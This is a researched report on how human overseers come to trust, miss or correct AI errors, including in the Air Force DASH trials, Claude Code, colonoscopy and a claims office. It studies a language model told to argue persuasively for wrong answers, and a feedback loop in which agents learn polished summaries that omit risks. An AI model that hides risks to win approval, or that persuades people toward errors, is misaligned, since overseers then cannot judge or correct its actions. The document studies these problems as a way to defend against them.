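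These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found training and simple practice insufficient. But practice with failures is very different from simple practice with a working aid. It also only reduces the problem, since even students who had seen the aid fail sometimes accepted false diagnoses. Both experiments tested students on the same day they saw the failures, so they can't show whether the effect would last through months of reliable operation.

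### Choosing which failures to show

Half a day of training is too short to show operators every way a system can fail. In 2019, Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed pathologists about an AI system for reading prostate biopsies. The pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and limitations before using it, as well as its reasons in individual cases.

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues then developed a way to choose the teaching examples automatically. Their 2022 method finds groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more, or less, than they do, and picks examples to represent each group. In 2023 they added a language model that describes each group in words, so that the trainee learns a rule. For the claims office, a rule might be "check the dates when the claimant has had more than two employers in a year".

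Practice with rules about when to rely on the AI raised people's accuracy at spotting traffic lights in blurry images by about 5%. It did not clearly help them answer multiple-choice questions, possibly because the AI's written explanations already gave them clues about when to trust it. Showing people the recommendations without the practice made their results worse.

Such methods need past cases with known answers, and they work best when errors fall into recognisable groups. An office can start with refusals that claimants overturned on appeal. It also has to revise the examples when the supplier updates the system, or clerks may keep checking for a fault the supplier has fixed and miss a new one.

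### Why feedback matters

Operators learn little from an AI's mistakes if nobody points them out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, to test whether people can learn how reliable an AI is without being told when it was wrong. Participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, in most cases a large language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far people would follow the model.

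The third experiment is the most useful for trainers. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive either the correct answer after each question or no feedback. Some students got a one-line hint with the AI's answer instead of a conversation. For each student, the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to that answer.

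| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much students resisted it. After four conversations with a model that was wrong every time, almost half the students still let it talk them out of a correct answer. With feedback, students became much more resistant to a model with a bad record.

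But feedback also increased over-reliance. Every switch in the table is a mistake, and students who had seen proof that the AI was right four times in a row gave up a correct answer more often (67%) than students who had seen no proof (38%). Feedback showed them how accurate the AI had been so far, but it did not help them recognise its first error. A training course in which the system is always right could therefore increase over-reliance, and good feedback would make the effect stronger.

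The first two experiments used questions people felt unsure about, and the AI's last answer was right about half the time. With feedback, people adopted the AI's last answer 95% of the time if it had been helpful and 61% if it had been unhelpful. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in the AI and lose it when they see evidence of errors. A briefing meant to build clerks' confidence in a new system may therefore address the wrong problem.

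People's opinions of the AI also changed more readily than their behaviour. In the second experiment, participants who got no feedback still rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed both equally.

Knowing the subject gave people some protection against the AI's wrong answers. On questions they had felt sure about, the AI persuaded them more often when it was right than when it was wrong (81% versus 48% in conversations without feedback in the third experiment). On the questions they felt unsure about at the end of the first two experiments, right and wrong answers were about equally persuasive. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that training clerks in the benefit rules helps them judge individual recommendations, which knowing the AI's error rate alone cannot do.

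A good record made human advisors more persuasive, but by much less than it did the AI. In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, an AI that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisors, who also had to argue for assigned answers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

Most offices do not use a system designed to mislead its operators, and few systems are wrong every time. The conversations were also short, averaging little more than a minute in the first experiment. A typical claims system shows only a recommendation, which is closer to the one-line hints that misled far fewer people than the conversations did. If the office replaces that screen with a chat assistant that gives arguments for its recommendations, clerks may need more training to resist its errors.

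At work, clerks seldom find out whether they were wrong to refuse a claim, and those who do may wait months for an appeal. When they practice on closed claims, a trainer can tell them within seconds.

### Learning from an AI's confidence

Operators also have to judge their own reliability, since one who is too sure of a first impression will override the system at the wrong times. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people can become better calibrated by watching an AI express uncertainty. The 300 participants, all beginners, estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a "blast", a type of immature cell that indicates cancer when too many are present.

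Participants first judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each, and then another 100, seeing the AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback. The AI was about 94% accurate for everyone, but the researchers displayed its predictions in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and usually close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

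Only the overcautious display improved people's calibration. In that group, calibration error, the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and how often they were right to expect a blast, fell from 0.063 to about 0.041. This means the typical gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The error hardly changed in the other two groups. When the overcautious group rated a cell 90% likely to be a blast, it was one about 65% of the time at the beginning and 77% at the end, according to the researchers' model and ignoring a small general bias.

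Beginners were right only about 70% of the time, but almost half their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The accurate, well-calibrated AI also gave very confident estimates, so it didn't show beginners the caution they needed, whereas the overcautious AI did.

However, people became more cautious about every cell instead of learning which ones deserved more doubt. Their accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points, about the same as in the other groups. In Lee and See's terms, their calibration improved, but their resolution did not improve detectably more than the other groups' did. A clerk who learned only this general caution would be less sure about every claim, including the 980 that the system gets right, and no better at finding the 20 that it gets wrong.

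The experiment is still useful for designing training, because it shows that the best display for learning may differ from the best display for work. The office should show clerks the system's real probabilities at work, but it could show more cautious ones during training if it tells clerks about the change. The researchers likewise say that the accurate figure should remain available and that any altered version should be explicit. Nobody knows yet whether the benefit would extend to experienced staff, or whether it lasts, since the final test took place in the same session.

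### The Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has given operators practice with AI in far more realistic conditions. In its DASH experiments, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one decision function from the Transformational Model, its map of command decisions. The teams work beside experienced battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, and change the tools in response to their comments.

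*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how the first experiment measured the benefit of the new tools. US and Canadian battle managers completed a simulated combat scenario without the tools, then worked through similar scenarios with them. They needed very little training to use the tools. Feedback on confidence was positive, but the article calls this evidence anecdotal.

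The second experiment, in July 2025, covered the choice of a weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools produced 30 times as many options as the human teams. But The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, as saying that the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds.

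In the third experiment, held in September 2025, crews and machines developed whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting forces. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the results. In May 2026, an Air Force experiment called MASH combined tools for all three functions in one workflow. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) describes how operators from both services looked for weaknesses in the tools' reasoning and reported them to developers sitting behind them.

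| Experiment | Decision | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Decisions took a seventh of the time | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors at about the human rate |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | About 8 seconds, compared with 16 minutes | Accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which course of action to take | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's options were viable, compared with 48% of people's |
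| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time that one took before, by one captain's account | No figures |

The gain in speed is too large to doubt, but its exact size is uncertain. In the first experiment, crews had practised on a similar scenario before they used the tools. The captain in the last row was comparing the tool with his team's work a week earlier, so some of the improvement may come from a week of practice. The analysis of MASH was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared.

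The quality figures for DASH 3 warrant more caution because they compare the best machine with typical human performance. Seven teams took part. If seven equally good tools each produced viable options 80% of the time, and judges scored 20 options from each, the best score would average about 91% by luck alone. It would be fairer to compare the typical tool with the typical crew, or the best tool with the best crew. The typical tool may still have done much better than 48%, but Henley's article gives no figure for it.

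The 97% also describes the machine's options, while the outcome of a battle depends on the option the crew chooses. Crews that choose carefully may avoid most of the unworkable plans, both their own and the machine's, but crews that take the first suggestion on the screen will act on 3 unworkable plans in every 100 even with the best tool.

### Whether growing trust was justified

Operators began DASH 3 with doubts, but Henley reports that their trust increased steadily as they used the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first because planning a course of action is complex. Nguyen then found the tools easy to use and described some of their output as "about 80% solutions", which were imperfect but a good starting point.

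Higher trust may have been appropriate, for example if the operators had expected the tools to be useless and they turned out to be good. Distrust can also do harm. The War Zone describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it was dangerous. Nguyen's remark also suggests some awareness of the tools' limits.

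But trust would probably have grown in the same way even if the operators had learned nothing about those limits. In the Berlin experiments, trust rose with each block of correct diagnoses until the aid failed. If 97% of a tool's options are workable, an operator who uses 20 of them has a 54% chance of never meeting an unworkable one. The team running DASH 3 observed no invented or nonsensical output from the tools, so operators got no practice in catching it. The simulation also could not fully include weather. Staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually, so operators may have had little practice with the kind of error that Claude described.

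The Air Force could test whether operators' trust became better calibrated by planting unworkable plans among the tools' options on the first and last days. Suppose operators accept 60% of workable plans and 20% of unworkable ones on the first day. If they accept 90% of workable plans and 50% of unworkable ones on the last day, they trust the tools more but catch only 50% of unworkable plans, down from 80%. If they instead accept 90% and 10%, practice has made them better at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. Operators could truthfully report more trust in either case, so their reports alone wouldn't show whether calibration had improved.

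Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during the second experiment, but the Department of War's account gives no workload scores. Two accounts of the latest DASH, held in July 2026, also omit them. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* says that workload data supported the conclusion that air and space operators face similar mental demands. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the experiment, says that good human-machine teaming can free up an operator's mental resources. None of the articles on the series reports how often operators accepted workable and unworkable recommendations.

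Freeing mental resources also helps only if operators use some of them for checking. Operators could report a lower workload because the tool does the tedious work, or because they have stopped examining its plans. Distinguishing the two requires reliance rates as well as workload scores.

Two features of the series would suit a training programme. In MASH, operators deliberately searched for the tools' weaknesses instead of waiting for failures. In the July 2026 experiment, software showed operators and developers measurements of their decision process after each trial. If it also showed whether their chosen plan would have worked, they would get the kind of feedback that mattered in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. However, developers changed the tools quickly during the sprints, so what an operator learned about a weakness might have been out of date within days.

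### A training programme for the claims office

New clerks should first work through some claims without the AI system, until they can decide ordinary ones correctly and know where to find each fact. The Berlin students learned to find faults by hand before they used the aid. None of the experiments isolated the effect of this step, but a clerk who can't judge a claim unaided is unlikely to catch the system's error on it.

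Clerks should then use the real interface on closed claims that include examples of each function they rely on failing. Among 40 claims, six might have a wrong recommendation and four might lack a flag that the system should have raised. One failure should come early, before a run of correct answers leads clerks to trust the system too much. The trainer should give the right answer after every claim, even when the system was right, so that clerks don't learn to reject everything. For a few claims, the trainer should also ask what was in the key document, to identify clerks who open files without taking them in.

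At six minutes a claim, this takes four hours and costs 100 euros of the clerk's time. It pays for itself if the clerk later catches one more wrong refusal, which would otherwise do 800 euros of harm.

Ten failures in 40 claims is far above the real rate of 2%, and clerks who get used to that rate may object too often when they start work. The trainer should tell them the real rate and finish with a longer set in which errors are much rarer. This precaution is reasonable but untested, since none of these experiments compared different failure rates in training.

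The office should judge the course by how often clerks over-rely or under-rely on the system when they handle new claims. Clerks who accept too many wrong recommendations need to practise on the kinds they missed, while those who reject too many right ones need more examples of the system working well.

Clerks should repeat part of the course whenever the supplier changes the system or appeals reveal a new type of error. It is unknown how often they need to repeat it otherwise. The monthly seeded claims that a clerk missed can be used as examples in the next session.

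## How attention, trust and skill change with long use

Training prepares clerks for their first weeks with an AI system. After several months, a clerk may check fewer recommendations because the system has nearly always been right, or because the clerk has learned which ones need checking. A log of opened documents would look the same in both cases. The clerk may also have lost some of the skill needed to recognise errors.

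### What experienced users of Claude Code do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without their approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

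Anthropic concludes that new users approve an agent's actions one at a time and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users focus their attention on the moments that need it. A more sceptical reading is that people check less as they get used to the tool. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", although they give the agent much more freedom.

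Users who switch to automatic approval can interrupt the agent more often yet stop it less often overall, because they no longer refuse individual actions. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. A new user who gets five prompts per turn would therefore refuse at least one in about 14% of turns and, counting interruptions, stop the agent in about 18%. A user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns would stop it half as often.

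Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. They also interrupted when they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

The comparison has several confounds, including which users keep using the tool. Suppose 80 of every 100 new users are cautious and auto-approve 10% of their sessions, while the other 20 are permissive and auto-approve 60%. The average is 20%. If all the permissive users reach 750 sessions but only 13 of the cautious ones do, the average rises to about 40% without anyone changing their habits. The people who reached 750 sessions were unusual. They must have averaged about five sessions a day, because the auto-approval data cover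 users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published the results five months later.

Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some people may have wanted fewer prompts than the default settings gave them but taken a while to change those settings. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of the quality of supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. To tell whether this or reduced attention explains the fall, researchers would have to plant errors in the sessions of new and experienced users and compare the share of errors each group catches.

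Anthropic also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. A benefits clerk can't test a refusal before issuing it, so a clerk who copies an experienced programmer's habits may catch far fewer mistakes.

### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors performed without AI after four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others.

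The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

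The trial randomised which days had AI but could not randomise the periods before and after AI was introduced, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

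The details give further reasons for caution. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would also happen if their autumn rates had been high by chance. Five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the other 14 dropped by 2.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers describe it as hypothesis-generating.

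Long use of AI could plausibly change doctors' habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software's marks may keep waiting when working without it. Such a habit might be quicker to correct than a real loss of skill, but until it is corrected, it is just as bad for the patient.

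In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether an effect remains after the AI is removed. Their Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

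| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI's removal |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI's removal |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear when doctors stop using AI. But their trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

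A Japanese study makes the idea of a temporary effect less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues) followed a hospital that put AI in half its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Like the Polish doctors, its doctors kept working both with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Improvement over the three years could have masked a loss here too. Together, the three studies suggest that unaided performance can fall but often doesn't, and they don't establish whether AI caused the fall in Poland.

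The Polish result also matters for trials that switch AI on and off for the same doctors. If regular use of AI weakens doctors' unaided work, these trials will overstate AI's benefit. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of 2.9 percentage points. But before AI was introduced, they had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients, 3.1 points more than they later found with AI. Neither difference is statistically significant.

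Even a real loss of skill may be acceptable where the AI is always available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI significantly raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills its staff need when the AI is absent or misleading.

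That condition is hard to meet for anyone who oversees an AI, because they need their unaided skill every day to check it, even if it never breaks down.

### Direct answers and later errors

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on AI systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

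Spatola's article, written for policymakers, gives no sample or effect sizes, so an office can't use it to estimate how many errors its clerks would miss. But the finding fits the evidence from training that a run of correct answers makes people more likely to accept the first wrong one. It also explains why an office might overlook the problem, because direct answers make clerks faster and make the results look better during the months when the system is right.

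*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports similar results. Participants solved problems alone, then with access to AI, then on a test without it. Most used the AI to get answers directly, while 27% asked only for hints or clarification and 12% reported not using it. Those who got direct answers solved 65% of the test problems, less than any other group, and skipped the most. They also did worse than they had when first working alone, while the other groups did as well as before or better.

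Participants chose how to use the AI, so those losing interest may have both asked for answers and given up sooner. The comparison with their first test shows that they weren't simply weaker from the start, but it can't show when or why their motivation changed.

Because time pressure and productivity targets can strengthen this reliance, Spatola recommends testing whether people can detect failures both when they start and after repeated exposure. A claims office could also give clerks direct answers for routine payments but only the relevant facts for some refusals, so that they still have to make some decisions themselves.

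### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the broadest version of this case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They extend Bainbridge's argument about control rooms to AI agents, claiming that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires, and that beginners may never acquire them.

Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and improve AI agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, developers may unintentionally train agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even harder.

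In an invented example, an agent can describe its plan candidly, including the risks, or in a polished summary that leaves them out. Alert users approve 90% of candid plans but only 70% of polished ones, because they notice that something is missing. Tired users approve 80% of candid plans and 95% of polished ones. If a quarter of users are tired, candid plans get more approvals (88% against 76%). If three-quarters are tired, polished plans get more (89% against 83%), so training on approvals would favour polished plans. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe the loop as potential and have not measured it. A developer could check for it by comparing approvals with a separate audit of whether the agent's actions were right.

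Their remedies include changes to the interface, such as asking for the user's judgment first, but also changes to how organisations arrange the work:

- Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between aided and unaided versions of it.
- Organisations enforce breaks and split long periods of oversight between several people.
- Managers plant known errors, and a missed one leads to a break, a change of task or retraining.
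- Reviewers don't benefit personally from approving the output, and have no targets that reward volume.

These measures have the advantage of not relying on operators to notice their own decline. The paper also proposes monitoring reviewers, for example by checking whether they spend less time on each case while approving the same share. That pattern could also mean that reviewers have become more skilled, so an office would need seeded errors to interpret it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to rate employees.

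One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions over many steps, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This reply is only partly convincing, because the Claude Code data may show such an adaptation. Experienced users moved from approvals to monitoring, although nobody has shown that this works.

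Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper argues that they help but can't make up for exhausting shifts or a reviewer's lack of subject knowledge. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper responds that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that alignment methods based on human ratings depend on the same human judgment that is weakening.

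The paper is a position paper with no experiment, and much of its evidence comes from settings other than overseeing agents. The mixed colonoscopy results suggest that organisations should test for loss of skill rather than assume it. Some tasks may also not be worth preserving for people. If an automated check stops far more dangerous commands than human reviewers do, as in Anthropic's test, it may be better to use practice time for decisions that need knowledge of the claimant or of the user's goals.

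### When an update makes learned trust wrong

Operators can misjudge a system after an update even if they have lost none of their skill. Experienced users have learned when to rely on the system and when to reject its output, but after an update that knowledge may be out of date, and they may not be able to tell in what way. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem update opacity. It is greatest for users who knew the old version well and were confident in it.

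An update can make the system more accurate but the final decisions worse. Suppose clerks have learned that the claims system rarely errs on simple claims and often errs on complex ones, so they catch only 10% of its mistakes on simple claims and 70% on complex ones.

| Claims per day | Wrong recommendations, before → after update | Errors that get past the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 600 simple | 2 → 7 | 1.8 → 6.3 |
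| 400 complex | 18 → 8 | 5.4 → 2.4 |
| All 1,000 | 20 → 15 | 7.2 → 8.7 |

More wrong decisions now reach claimants, even though the supplier can truthfully say that errors have fallen by a quarter. Clerks will be slow to notice the increase, because in a five-day week they used to find one error among the simple claims and now find three or four among 3,000.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a formal test for avoiding this. Let *m*(*x*) mean that the user trusts the AI on case *x*, and *A*(*x*, *u*) that *u* is the right action in that case. An update from model *h*₁ to *h*₂ is locally compatible with the user's trust if, for every *x*,

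*m*(*x*) ∧ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

The definition requires the new version to be right wherever the old version was right and the user trusts the AI. The update in the table fails because it adds at least five errors a day to claims on which clerks trust the AI. Few updates would pass in every possible case, but an office can measure how far an update falls short by running both versions on the same closed claims and counting those that only the old version got right. It can count these separately for the kinds of claim its clerks seldom check.

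People don't reliably adjust their trust by themselves when a system changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it perform worse. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) notes that people may also lose trust when an update changes a system's explanations, even if its decisions stay the same. Clerks might then reject correct recommendations because the wording looks unfamiliar.

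A notice that the system has changed can help, depending on what it tells users. *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that just telling users about an update can help restore their trust after failures. That is useful if the update fixed the failures, but if it made the system worse, the notice would restore unwarranted trust. A notice such as "The new version makes more mistakes on claims with one employer and fewer on claims with several" is better than "We have improved the system" because it tells clerks where to change their checking.

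### Unaided work and refresher practice

Regular unaided work is the most common proposal for preserving skill. van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" periods, in routine work or simulation, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without AI. But after AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and their unaided detection fell anyway. If AI use caused that decline, this much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

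One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out at the time. A claims office can give clerks better practice by having them assess closed claims without the AI's recommendation and then showing them the right answer. Because the claims are closed, no claimant loses the benefit of the AI. At six minutes a claim, 20 claims a month take each clerk two hours, which costs 50 euros.

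The results would also eventually show whether skill is declining. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, at the usual 95% confidence, the office needs about 200 unaided claims from each of the two periods it compares. Four clerks together would complete 200 in two and a half months, but one clerk would take ten. The office can learn fairly soon whether its clerks as a group are losing skill, but it should be wary of judging an individual from a few bad months.

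Clerks need different practice cases when the system is updated. The most useful are closed claims that the old and new versions decide differently, especially those the new version gets wrong and clerks would normally accept without checking. Working through some of these with clerks before the new version goes live shows them its weaknesses before claimants have to appeal. The office should also include a few of the new errors in the next month's seeded claims, since clerks may remember the notice but keep their old habits.
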